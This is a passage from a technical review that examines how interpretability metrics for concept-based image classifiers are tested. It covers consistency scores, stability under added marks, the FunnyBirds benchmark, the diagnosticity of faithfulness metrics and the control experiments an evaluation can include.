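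Results with other networks also suggest that the score depends heavily on how the images are made and measured. Consistency at 2m rose from 85.5% to 93.8% with ProgressiveGAN, the generator that seemed to change faces more strongly. Replacing the ResNet50 behind the bird model with a ResNet101 raised consistency from 85.0% to 94.0%, with no change in accuracy. Parekh and colleagues attribute this improvement to better features in the larger network. But the test uses the same network to convert the generated images into numbers, so the replacement changed how consistency was measured as well as the concepts.

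VisCoIN's advantage disappears on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where FLINT scored 96.2% and VisCoIN 94.3%. An ordinary decoder can produce such simple pictures well, so FLINT's lower scores on birds and cars may be due as much to its decoder as to its concepts. A fairer comparison would set the activation for each system so that the images changed by the same amount, measured by LPIPS distance, for instance, before training the classifier.

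### High scores without a single meaning

The ProgressiveGAN version of VisCoIN has a concept that Parekh and colleagues call "Smile + long hair", because turning it up produces both. If the two always change together, the effect is consistent, and a classifier could recognise it from either the mouth or the hair. Parekh and colleagues don't report this concept's score, but nothing in the test would lower it for combining two features. A user who looked only at the mouth might name the concept "smile" and then misunderstand every prediction that depended on the hair.

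A concept can get a perfect consistency score even when its effect differs between images. Suppose that turning it up gives half the birds a red eye and the other half a yellow breast, and that no bird had either feature before. Let r be 1 if the bird has a red eye and 0 otherwise, and define y the same way for a yellow breast. Every image with the concept at zero has r + y = 0, and every image with it turned up has r + y = 1, so a linear classifier that adds the two features separates them perfectly. Training the classifier on some species and testing it on others could reveal the problem. If red eyes appeared only in cowbirds and yellow breasts only in warblers, a classifier trained on cowbirds would do no better than chance on warblers.

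Pooling hides another kind of inconsistency. Because step 3 combines the features from all positions, a red patch on the eye and a similar red patch on the wing can produce nearly the same 512 numbers. Parekh and colleagues suggest subtracting the ordinary reconstruction from the image with the raised activation, which would help here by making only the changed regions stand out. They warn that this subtraction misses some changes. If a concept makes feathers blacker, for example, the pixel values fall, and the user has to subtract in the other direction to see where the change is.

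The test also sets the activations by hand, so it doesn't check when the extractor activates the concept in real photographs. The decoder's input differs by the same amount in the same place for every pair of images, and the score measures whether the decoder turns that difference into a recognisable change. Training gives some reason to expect that what the decoder draws will match what the extractor detects, because the decoder had to reconstruct photographs from the extractor's activations. But if the "red eye" activation had risen with dark foliage in the training photographs, the decoder could have learnt to draw foliage, a red eye or both, and any of these could be perfectly consistent.

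### Do the changes match bird parts that people have labelled?

Parekh and colleagues ran another test on the bird data, which comes with 312 yes-or-no labels for the appearance of bird parts. Nobody has labelled the generated images, so they trained a ResNet-50 to predict the labels. For each concept, they took the test photographs from classes where its relevance exceeds 0.5 and generated pairs of images with the activation at zero and at 3m. A label counts as affected in an image if its predicted probability rises by more than a threshold τ. The concept's score is the share of images in which its most often affected label changes:

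part consistency = max over labels j of (images in which the probability of j rises by more than τ) / (all images for the concept)

| Threshold τ | VisCoIN | FLINT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77.7 ± 13.2 | 56.6 ± 27.5 |
| 0.1 | 64.4 ± 16.1 | 39.6 ± 27.1 |
| 0.2 | 41.7 ± 15.7 | 18.8 ± 20.8 |

VisCoIN again performs best, this time on a test that requires the changes to match an attribute people have named. A concept that turned the eyes red on half the birds and the breast yellow on the other half would score only about 50% on this test, but could score 100% on the classifier test.

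The figures are less impressive in absolute terms. For the average VisCoIN concept, the predicted probability of even the best-matching label rises by the threshold of 0.2 in only 41.7% of images. This may be because some concepts represent a property that none of the 312 labels describes. In other images, the bird may already have the property when the concept's activation is zero, and a predicted probability that starts at 0.9 cannot rise by 0.2. The label predictor may also be unreliable on generated images because it learnt from labelled photographs.

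Choosing the best of 312 labels also inflates the scores. Suppose a concept has no particular meaning, but changing it disturbs the image enough that each label's probability rises above the threshold in 30% of cases, independently of the others. With 30 images, about as many as the test set has for one species, the most often affected label would typically rise in 16 of them, giving the concept a score of 53% by luck. Real labels are correlated, which reduces the effect, and most concepts have more than 30 images. But interpreting a score like 64.4% requires a random baseline, which the results don't include. FLINT has fewer highly relevant concepts per class, so its concepts probably have fewer images each and benefit more from this luck, which makes VisCoIN's lead more convincing.

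The maximum also hides whether a concept has several meanings. If turning up a concept always produced both a red eye and a black wing, it would score 100%, the same as if it produced only a red eye. Reporting how many labels a concept affects in most images would show the difference, at least for properties that have labels.

### FaCT's C²-score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure consistency by checking whether the pixels to which FaCT traces a concept's activation show similar things in different photographs. This test doesn't change any activations. They compare the pixels using DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. Other researchers have used its features to match corresponding parts of different objects.

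For each image I, let a(p) be the share of the concept's activation that comes from pixel p, and h(p) the DINOv2 feature vector at that pixel. The concept's embedding in the image is the weighted average

e(I) = Σ_p a(p) · h(p)

If most of the activation comes from a cyclist's helmet, e(I) will be close to DINOv2's features for the helmet. The next step compares these embeddings between images. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each pair counts in proportion to the concept's activation in both images, with the activations s(I) scaled to add up to 1:

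consistency = Σ s(I) · s(J) · cos(e(I), e(J)), summed over all pairs of different images

Take three photographs with embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) and weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cosines are 0.8 for the first and second photographs, 0 for the first and third, and 0.6 for the second and third. Each pair appears twice in the sum, once in each order, so the consistency is

2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.312

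The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus that of a random concept, whose attribution maps are random.

DINOv2's features are too coarse for individual pixels, so the researchers enlarged them with another network, LoftUp. The enlarged features were somewhat similar even in unrelated images. A point on a broom, for example, resembled points in photographs that had nothing to do with brooms. This similarity would have made every concept look more consistent than it was, so the researchers subtracted the average feature of the whole data set, which largely removed it.

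The usual baseline for FaCT's concepts is the individual channels of a B-cos network without a concept layer. At the last block of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the channels scored 0.09 for consistency and FaCT's concepts scored 0.37. At the third block of a DenseNet-121, the scores were 0.11 and 0.39. On the bird data, FaCT raised the score from 0.24 to 0.37 at the third block of a ResNet-34 and from 0.32 to 0.58 at the fourth. FaCT's concepts also scored higher than CRAFT's, which are specific to one class.

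### Why a perfect concept can't score 1

The sum leaves out pairs that consist of an image and itself, but the weights still include their share. If a concept is equally active in n images, each has a weight of 1/n. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different images, each with a weight of 1/n², so even if every cosine is 1, the total is only

n(n − 1) / n² = 1 − 1/n

The limit is lower still when a few images dominate. In the example with three photographs, it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62. Dividing 0.312 by 0.62 gives 0.50, the weighted average cosine, which is easier to interpret.

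Parchami-Araghi and colleagues test each concept on the 5% of its activating images where it is strongest. They use at least ten images, or all of them if fewer than ten activate the concept, and they discard concepts that are active in fewer than five. The limit is therefore 0.8 for a concept with five equally weighted images, 0.9 with ten and 0.998 with 500. They describe no correction for this in their appendix. This has little effect on common concepts but puts rare ones at a disadvantage.

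Selecting the top 5% has a less obvious effect in the other direction, because it tests sparse concepts on fewer images. For example, an ordinary channel active in 40,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images would be tested on 2,000 of them, while a sparse concept active in 1,000 would be tested on only 50. The 50 images that activate a concept most strongly are likely to look more alike than the top 2,000. This may explain part of the gap between 0.09 and 0.37, and testing every concept on the same number of images would show how much.

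The comparison with CRAFT has another problem. All the photographs for one of its concepts come from the same class, and DINOv2 features are similar across photographs of one class, whichever regions are compared. A random concept has a consistency of 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class. Subtracting 0.40 removes CRAFT's advantage but also lowers the highest score it can reach. With ten equally weighted images, a perfect CRAFT concept would get 0.9 − 0.40 = 0.50, while a perfect concept shared across classes would get 0.90. A score of 0.25 would therefore be half the maximum for CRAFT but less than a third of the maximum for FaCT. Dividing each score by its own maximum would put the two on the same scale.

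None of this affects the comparison between FaCT and the channels on birds with respect to class, because both sets of concepts cover all the species.

### What it means to rely on another network's features

The C²-score treats two image regions as similar if their DINOv2 features are similar, which may not match human judgment. Many of FaCT's early concepts are simple patterns such as curves, red dots or a yellow colour. A person looking for curves would see a car wheel and an archway as similar, but DINOv2 may give them quite different features because it also represents the objects the curves belong to. The curve concept would then get a low score even though it is consistent.

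Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that the score ranks concepts much as people do, but they tested this only on late-layer concepts, which more often represent objects and their parts. For curves and colours, agreement between DINOv2 and people is still an assumption. DINOv2 may also miss the same distinctions as the classifier. If neither network distinguishes two kinds of fur, a concept that mixes them will still score as consistent.

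The score handles some mixed concepts better than VisCoIN's classifier test. Suppose a concept responds to helmets in half of its images and to muzzles in the other half, and that DINOv2's features for the two are at right angles. Half of the pairs then have a cosine of 1 and half have a cosine of 0, so with many images the consistency is about 0.5. But like the classifier test, C² can't distinguish one property from two that always occur together. If the concept always responds to a helmet and a bicycle wheel in the same photograph, e(I) blends both in every image, and the score is close to 1.

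The C²-score also depends on the attribution maps. FaCT's maps add up exactly to the concept's activation, while CRAFT's are enlarged from a coarse grid and may spill over onto the background. If two methods found the same concept but one located it less precisely, their scores would differ. That may be reasonable when a user will see the maps, but the score then reflects both the concept and the method of locating it.

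### Comparing concepts with annotated parts

People can also supply the standard of similarity. In Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' account, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-explainable Part-prototype Networks*, compare the region that activates a concept with object parts that people have outlined. The comparison first turns the attribution map into a yes-or-no mask, then calculates the overlap with the outlined part:

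intersection over union = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

If a prototype's mask and the outline of a bird's head each cover 1,000 pixels and share 800, the overlap is 800/1,200, or 0.67. By this standard, a prototype is consistent if it overlaps strongly with the head across photographs, rather than matching the head in one and the tail in the next. The score is easy to understand and doesn't require a second network to judge similarity.

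The drawback is that the concept has to match a part that somebody chose to outline. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues looked for FaCT concepts in PartImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs with outlined parts, and found several that had no outline, including a ship's mast, grass, a helmet and a floral dress. Another concept responded to the blaze on a dog's face, the pale stripe between the eyes, but the annotations outline only larger parts. If the blaze covers 300 pixels inside a head of 3,000, a concept that finds it perfectly every time has an overlap of only 0.1 with the head.

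Part annotations therefore suit prototype networks for birds, whose designers expect the concepts to be bird parts. They suit FaCT less well, because its concepts can be colours, textures or whole scenes and can occur in many classes. For these concepts, the C²-score is probably better, despite its dependence on DINOv2. A low overlap with annotated parts could mean that the concept has no stable meaning or that nobody outlined what it detects, and one would have to look at the images to tell which.

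### Small changes that move a prototype

An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when the image changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Part-prototype networks can be unstable in a particular way, because ProtoPNet explains each similarity by showing only the closest cell in its grid.

Suppose that for one prototype, the cell over a bird's eye is at a distance of 0.50 and a cell in the background is at 0.52. With its small constant set to 0.0001, ProtoPNet's formula gives a similarity of 1.61. Slightly compressing the photograph then changes the distances to 0.53 for the eye and 0.51 for the background. The similarity falls only to 1.58, so the prediction hardly changes, but the explanation now points at the background instead of the eye. An evaluator who checked only the activations would miss this, so a stability test for prototypes also has to record the location of the closest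 cell.

In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the instability to the fixed patch size. A prototype for a car's grille may need a region larger than one patch, in which case several neighbouring patches match it about equally well. They argue that smaller patches don't help because each shows too little of the object to be meaningful.

Their model, PCMNet, learns the regions instead. It assigns each position in the feature grid to one of K parts or to the background, and one of its training penalties encourages each part to mean the same thing in every image. With f_p for the features of part p in an image and c_p for a learnt centre, the penalty is

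Σ_p max(0, ‖f_p − c_p‖ − 0.3) + (1/K) Σ_{p<q} max(0, 1.5 − ‖c_p − c_q‖)

The first sum is zero when every part lies within 0.3 of its centre, so the wing of a crow can still differ from the wing of a gull. The second sum pushes the centres of different parts at least 1.5 apart. Alehdaghi and colleagues report that PCMNet's explanations are more robust than those of patch-based networks when something covers part of the object.

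The penalty measures distance in the network's own feature space, where two regions can be close without looking alike to a person, as in the ProtoTree example. Evidence that PCMNet's parts are consistent therefore has to come from outside the network.

### Adding a date or a logo

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, tested stability with photographs of the retina. They added an irrelevant mark to each image, either a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service, and checked whether the explanation changed. They audited MedSAM, which outlines regions in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about pictures. Both systems report on lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Neither is an interpretable-by-design classifier, but the method needs only a score for each concept, so one could apply it to a bottleneck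 model.

ConceptSMILE explains a concept score by blacking out parts of the image. It divides the image into about seven regions, blacks out a different combination of them in each of 50 copies, and records how much the concept score changes. It then fits a set of decision trees to predict the change from which regions were blacked out, giving more weight to copies that still resemble the original. The important regions are those that change the score most when blacked out.

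Mollapour and colleagues compare the explanations before and after adding the date or logo using the Jaccard index, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The table gives the range over four data sets, with ten images from each.

| Concept | Added | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Date | 0.43–0.60 | 0.98–1.00 |
| | Logo | 0.25–0.51 | 0.67–1.00 |
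| Blood vessels | Date | 0.66–0.72 | 0.60–1.00 |
| | Logo | 0.25–0.43 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | Date | 0.96–0.98 | 0.43–0.67 |
| | Logo | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 |

MedSAM is most stable on the optic disc, which has a clear outline, and Qwen2.5-VL is most stable on lesions. But these values may rest on very little data. More than half of the 48 published values are 0.25, 0.43, 0.66, 0.67 or 1.00. Two sets of five elements have a Jaccard index of 0.25 if they share two, 0.43 if they share three, 0.67 if they share four and 1 if they share all five. Averages over ten images would be unlikely to equal these numbers so often, so many of the values probably come from a single comparison.

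A high stability score can also come from a model whose explanations depend little on the image. For example, a model that gave every patient the same lesion score would be perfectly stable. Qwen2.5-VL's explanations for lesions were almost perfectly stable when the researchers added a date. Yet when they hid the regions relevant to lesions, the size of the disturbance correlated only weakly with the change in the lesion score (0.18 to 0.45), and the correlation was not statistically significant in any of the four data sets. On ODIR5K, the stability was 1.00 and the correlation was 0.18.

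Instability can also be correct. If a logo changes how a classifier detects lesions, a faithful explanation should change too. An evaluator therefore has to record whether the concept's activation and the prediction changed along with the explanation. If they did, the problem is in the model, whereas if only the explanation changed, as with the prototype that moved to the background, the problem is in the explanation.

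### Running the explanation twice

Mollapour and colleagues use "consistency" for how little a concept's importance varies when they analyse the same image repeatedly with the same settings. For R runs with importance scores a₁ to a_R and mean ā, the variance is

Var = Σ_r (a_r − ā)² / (R − 1)

Most of the variation was small. The standard deviation for MedSAM's optic disc on one data set was 0.004, or 0.003 with a different way of weighting the copies. The largest standard deviation, for Qwen2.5-VL's optic disc, was 0.019. Some of the smallest entries must contain an error, because they list both the variance and the standard deviation as 0.000001, and the square root of that variance is 0.001. This undermines the ranking of the most repeatable concepts, but not the general finding that repeated runs mostly agreed.

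This test is useful for methods that involve chance, such as ConceptSMILE's random masking or the Sobol estimates that were compared with FaCT's contributions. It shows almost nothing about VisCoIN or FaCT. Once trained, they calculate activations and contributions with fixed arithmetic, so the same photograph always gets the same explanation, apart from tiny rounding differences.

### Do the same concepts come back after retraining?

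A harder test is to retrain the model, as Nauta and Seifert recommend for prototype networks. If two training runs on the same data produce equally accurate models with different concepts, the explanations partly reflect the random initialization.

Concepts from different runs must be matched before they can be compared, because concept 17 in one run may not correspond to concept 17 in another. For a sparse autoencoder like FaCT's, one can match concepts by comparing their dictionary vectors. Suppose one run learns the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The best one-to-one matching pairs (1, 0) with (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1) with (0.6, 0.8). Both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the average is also 0.8.

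Either dictionary can rebuild any two-dimensional feature vector exactly if activations can be negative, so accurate reconstruction doesn't determine which concepts the autoencoder will find. FaCT requires activations to be non-negative and allows only a few to be nonzero at a time. These constraints narrow the choice of concepts but may still leave more than one possible set.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a stability score from recent work on autoencoders to measure how well dictionaries for a DenseNet-121 matched across runs that allowed 8, 16 or 32 active concepts per position. The runs they compared used the same layer and dictionary size. The score was 0.76 at the second block and 0.70 at the fourth. They also noticed many of the same concepts at similar depths in different architectures.

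For comparison, they cite a score of 0.5 that *Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) reported for the same type of autoencoder trained from different random seeds. They describe their own scores as on par with the published ones, while acknowledging that the models, data sets and layers differ. The larger problem is that they varied the number of active concepts, whereas Fel and colleagues varied the seed. Their scores of 0.76 and 0.70 show that the concepts stay fairly stable when sparsity changes, but not how many would reappear with a new seed. The score of 0.5 suggests that it could be considerably fewer.

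An average match score also doesn't show how individual concepts changed. A score of 0.7 could mean that every concept shifted somewhat, or that 70% reappeared exactly and the rest have no counterpart. The second case would be easier to handle, because an engineer could train the autoencoder several times and show users only the concepts that recur.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also found that some of their autoencoders had many dead concepts, which never activate, or concepts active at more than 60% of positions. Among versions that performed similarly, they preferred those with fewer such concepts. That is a sensible way to choose a model, but someone who trained FaCT only once might get a worse set of concepts than the published one.

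Fel and colleagues designed their archetypal autoencoders to make dictionaries more stable, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues expect that FaCT could use such improvements directly. Stability alone would be a poor goal, because an autoencoder that always learnt the same 16,384 meaningless directions would be perfectly stable across runs. An evaluator would also need to report the C²-score of the recurring concepts.

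## Testing the metrics against known answers

Different measures of faithfulness or consistency can rank the same models differently. Researchers can't settle such a disagreement by checking the right answer, because nobody has a list of the concepts a real classifier used. To test a metric, they need a case where they already know which explanation is right, or at least which of two is better. They create such cases by making images whose contents they control or by deliberately making a good explanation worse.

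### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses cartoon birds built from five kinds of part: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The part designs can be combined in 2,592 ways, and 50 of these combinations, picked at random, serve as the species. A program renders every image, so it can also render the same bird without its beak.

Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so that the classifier was trained on incomplete birds as well as complete ones. An incomplete bird may match several species, so they counted every matching species as a correct answer during training.

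The known answer is how far the class score falls when one part disappears. In the single-deletion test, the evaluator ranks the five parts by these falls, ranks them again by the importance the explanation assigns to them, and calculates the rank correlation ρ between the two lists. The score is

single deletion = 1/2 + (average ρ) / 2

If an explanation swaps the two most important parts and ranks the rest correctly, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. Random rankings score 0.5 on average.

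A second test, target sensitivity, uses two species that the bird doesn't belong to, each sharing a different pair of parts with it. The explanation for each species should put more weight on the pair that species shares with the bird than the explanation for the other species does. Guessing scores 0.5 here too. A third score, completeness, measures whether the explanation includes enough parts to determine the prediction and leaves out irrelevant ones.

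The table gives the published results for four interpretable-by-design models. BagNet classifies small image patches separately and adds up the evidence. X-DNN is an ordinary network without bias terms. The last row shows VGG16, a black-box network explained afterwards by the heat-map method Grad-CAM.

| Model | Completeness | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
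| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| VGG16 with Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

BagNet has the highest mean of the 24 combinations that Hesse and colleagues tested, but the black box with Grad-CAM scores higher than the other three interpretable designs. The B-cos network ranks parts better than X-DNN but has lower completeness. Even BagNet's 0.76 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.52.

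That correlation may understate how good the explanations are. The "known answer" comes from removing one part at a time, which misses redundant parts. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that handles each part separately.

### ProtoPNet's score and a coding error

ProtoPNet's single-deletion score of 0.24 means an average rank correlation of −0.52, so its explanations ranked the parts worse than chance. Most of the low score came from a bug in the published code, which Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) found and fixed before rerunning the tests in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*. Hesse and colleagues had suggested that the cause was poorly localised prototypes and similarities that made little sense to people.

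Opłatek and colleagues also changed how the benchmark calculates importance from a ProtoPNet explanation. Hesse and colleagues had drawn a box around the region that matched each prototype and counted everything inside it as important. Opłatek and colleagues used the underlying similarity maps directly. In one example, the boxes covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, while the similarity map gave them 0.

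| Test | Published | Error fixed, boxes | Error fixed, maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names enough parts to identify the species | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Keeping only the named parts preserves the prediction | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Removing the named parts changes the prediction | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Leaves out irrelevant parts | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

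With the bug fixed, ProtoPNet ranks parts about as well as BagNet. With similarity maps, its single-deletion score is higher than any of the 24 in the original study. The first three scores fall because large boxes had inflated them. A large box covers nearly every part, and an explanation that includes every part easily passes those tests.

Target sensitivity remains low, so ProtoPNet still has trouble explaining why a bird resembles one species rather than another. Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 matches between test images and prototypes. Only 510 touched the same kind of part in both images, and 26.3% of the test patches touched no part of the bird. These counts probably also depend on how the patches were drawn, but unlike the single-deletion score, they concern whether the matches make sense to people.

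### Diagnosticity

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses known answers to score the metrics, rather than explanations as FunnyBirds does. Chan, Kong and Liang had noticed that metrics could completely contradict each other. On one sentence from a film review, one metric ranked the explanation method LIME first of four and another ranked it last.

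They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = Pr[ metric F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v ]

In the toy bird classifier, the correct explanation puts the red eye first, and removing the red eye lowers the probability of species A by 0.63. A random explanation is equally likely to put any of the three concepts first. If it starts with the yellow head or the long beak, removing that concept slightly raises the probability, so a metric that measures the drop scores the correct explanation higher. If it starts with the red eye, the two explanations tie. The metric's diagnosticity is therefore 2/3.

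A cruder metric records only whether removing the first concept changes the predicted class. Its diagnosticity on this photograph is also 67%. But if the model were so confident on nine out of ten photographs that removing any single concept left the predicted class unchanged, the cruder metric would tie the two explanations at 0 on those nine. Its diagnosticity would fall to about 7%, while that of the metric based on probabilities could stay at 67%.

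Chan and colleagues tested six metrics on two kinds of text classifier, a transformer (BERT) and a convolutional network (CNN), using two collections of film reviews and one of news articles. For each model and collection, they built 8,000 pairs, each containing an explanation from an established method and random importance scores for the same text. The table gives average diagnosticity as a percentage and the average number of times the classifier has to run.

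| What the metric records | BERT | CNN | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability without the top words (comprehensiveness) | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Fall in probability with only the top words (sufficiency) | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Correlation between importance and probability as words return (monotonicity) | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation between importance and the effect of removing each word | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
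| Share of words to remove before the class changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether the class changes without the top word | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are accurate and need few runs. The last metric does badly for the same reason as the cruder metric in the example. On the CNN, the gap between the top two metrics is about the size of sampling error, so their order means little.

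Ranking a "faithful" explanation above random scores is an easy test, yet even the best metric fails it about a quarter of the time. Evaluators usually have to choose between two serious methods, which is harder. The test may also favour removal metrics, because one of the methods used to produce the "faithful" explanations scores each word by removing it.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses unfaithful explanations that are more plausible than random scores. It edits a language model's knowledge to create different versions, for example one that treats Berlin as the capital of France and another that treats London as the capital. An explanation that is faithful to one version is unfaithful to the other, even though it reads just as well. The equivalent for birds would be to train one classifier that relies on red eyes and another that relies on dark foliage, then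 swap their explanations and check whether the metric detects the swap.

### Spoiling a perfect explanation

Kumar and Ahuja tested measures that rebuild the prediction from the concepts. They began with an explanation that had to be correct because it was the last layer of the classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on the Caltech-101 photographs. Each of the 101 classes had one concept, which was the direction of the class's weight vector, and the length of that vector was the concept's importance.

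Kumar and Ahuja then corrupted this explanation in two stages. They first replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, then replaced the concepts with random directions as well. A good measure should give the original explanation a perfect score and a worse score after each stage. The table shows how often the rebuilt prediction had the same top class as the model's prediction, followed by the probability error, which runs from 0 to 1.

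| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| Learnt mapping, trained on class probabilities | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| Learnt mapping, trained on class scores | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 |

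ICE's measure, which ignores the importances, does not detect the first stage at all. The learnt mapping from Yeh and colleagues' completeness score does worse. One version rates random concepts far above the perfect explanation, and the other does not distinguish between the three.

Part of this failure is probably due to poor training, since the perfect concepts contained the class scores up to a scale factor and the mapping still got only 9% of predictions right from them. With random concepts, training presumably fitted the mapping's million or so coefficients to whatever information about the image the concepts still contained. In both cases, the score depended more on the mapping than on the explanation.

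Only SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, passed. But SURF has the same form as the last layer, so it was almost certain to give the perfect explanation a perfect score. Its probability error also rises only from 0.862 to 0.883 when the concepts are made random, though its average score error rises more clearly, from 2.70 to 3.17. Testing SURF on explanations with smaller errors, such as swapped importances for two concepts, would show how sensitive it is.

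Kumar and Ahuja argued against deletion tests but didn't include them in this comparison. With only one concept per class, there would have been no order of concepts to test. The results therefore support SURF over the two older rebuilding measures but don't show how it compares with a deletion curve.

### Do repeated scores agree, and do they measure the right thing?

Even without a known answer, one can test whether a metric is reliable and valid. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) borrowed these two ideas from psychological testing in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. A metric is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures the intended property.

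They studied concepts inside small language models, mainly Pythia-70M. They measured faithfulness by strengthening or removing a concept and recording the change in the output, and readability by checking whether the words that activate a concept are related. For the main test, they took 100 concepts from individual neurons and 100 from a sparse autoencoder.

To test reliability, they first scored each concept twice and correlated the two sets of scores. They then compared scores across different subsets of the text with Cronbach's alpha:

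α = J/(J − 1) · (1 − Σⱼ Var(Xⱼ) / Var(X₁ + … + X_J))

where Xⱼ is a concept's score on subset j and J is the number of subsets. If the subsets disagree, their errors partly cancel in the sum, which makes its variance smaller and lowers α.

Li and colleagues required 0.9 on both tests and discarded four measures:

- A readability score from a language model failed the repeat test, probably because the language model's answers involve chance.
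- A faithfulness measure that slightly strengthens a concept and records the change in training loss varied too much between subsets.
- Two readability measures that count how often words occur together also varied too much between subsets.

One concept responded to compass directions, such as "north" and "eastern". A measure based on word meanings ranked it the most readable of the 200, but one of the discarded co-occurrence measures ranked it 172nd, because a text that mentions one direction often doesn't mention the others.

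The threshold of 0.9 is less strict than it sounds. If all subsets have equal variance and an average correlation of r, then α = Jr / (1 + (J − 1)r). Reaching 0.9 requires an r of 0.82 with two subsets, but only 0.47 with ten. Li and colleagues used ten batches of text. A discarded measure might therefore pass with more data, as they acknowledge.

A measure can be reliable without measuring the intended property. For example, the number of letters in a concept's name is the same in every run, but it does not measure faithfulness. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether measures of the same property correlate and measures of different properties do not. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of concept pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

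The average τ between faithfulness measures was about 0.5, so two measures typically ranked about three in four pairs in the same order. The τ between faithfulness and readability measures was only 0.0 to 0.3. Readability judged from the words that activate a concept was also nearly unrelated to readability judged from the words the concept makes more likely, with τ below 0.15. These results suggest that faithfulness and readability are separate properties, and that a single "interpretability score" would hide the difference.

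Agreement between measures can also come from a shared method. The faithfulness measures agreed more when they changed the concept in the same way or recorded the same kind of output. All of them change activations, so they could all be wrong if this produces unnatural activations. Only the readability measures had an outside standard, ratings by three people.

Li and colleagues argue that their faithfulness measures would work unchanged on image models because the measures require only activations and outputs, but they didn't test this. Someone evaluating FaCT could start by splitting the test images in half, calculating every concept's C²-score on each half, and checking whether the two sets of scores rank the concepts similarly.

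### Controls that any evaluation can include

Few research groups will build a synthetic data set or measure diagnosticity, but most could add a control to an existing test. A control repeats the test with something essential removed. If the score hardly changes, it didn't depend on what was removed.

| Control | How to run it | False conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | Replace the concepts with the same number of random ones and retrain whatever uses them | "Accurate predictions show that the concepts are meaningful" |
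| Shuffled relevances | Keep the concepts but reassign their relevances at random | "The prediction collapsed, so the explanation ranked the concepts correctly" |
| Untrained network | Produce the same explanations from a network with random weights | "The explanation shows what the network learnt" |
| Perfect explanation | Score an explanation that must be right, such as the weights of a linear head | "The low score shows that the explanation is unfaithful" |

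The toy classifier illustrates the second control. Removing its three concepts in order of relevance gave a deletion curve with an area of 0.39, where lower is better. The six possible orders give areas from 0.39 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.63. The explanation's order is the best of the six, but a random order would match it one time in six, so a single photograph is weak evidence that the explanation beats chance. If the explanation's order were the best of six on five photographs in a row, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 7,800.

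A control must also match the real test in everything except the property being tested. VisCoIN's random-removal baseline did not, because it included many barely active concepts.

Comparison with an untrained network matters most for explanations that people view as images. A heat map may outline a bird because the bird has sharp edges, and an untrained network may produce the same outline. For VisCoIN, the evaluator would randomise the classifier and the concept extractor but keep the pretrained generator. If raising an activation still changed the generated birds in striking ways, those changes would be due to the generator.

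Controls can also expose mistakes in the code. ProtoPNet's published single-deletion score was far below the 0.5 that random rankings would get, even though random rankings contain no information about the model. Reporting a random baseline beside the score might have led someone to look for the bug sooner.

### From cartoon birds to photographs

Researchers still use FunnyBirds. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses its exact part outlines to check whether a prototype keeps matching the same part. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) include it in their tests of a model that attaches a fixed set of prototypes to a frozen network.

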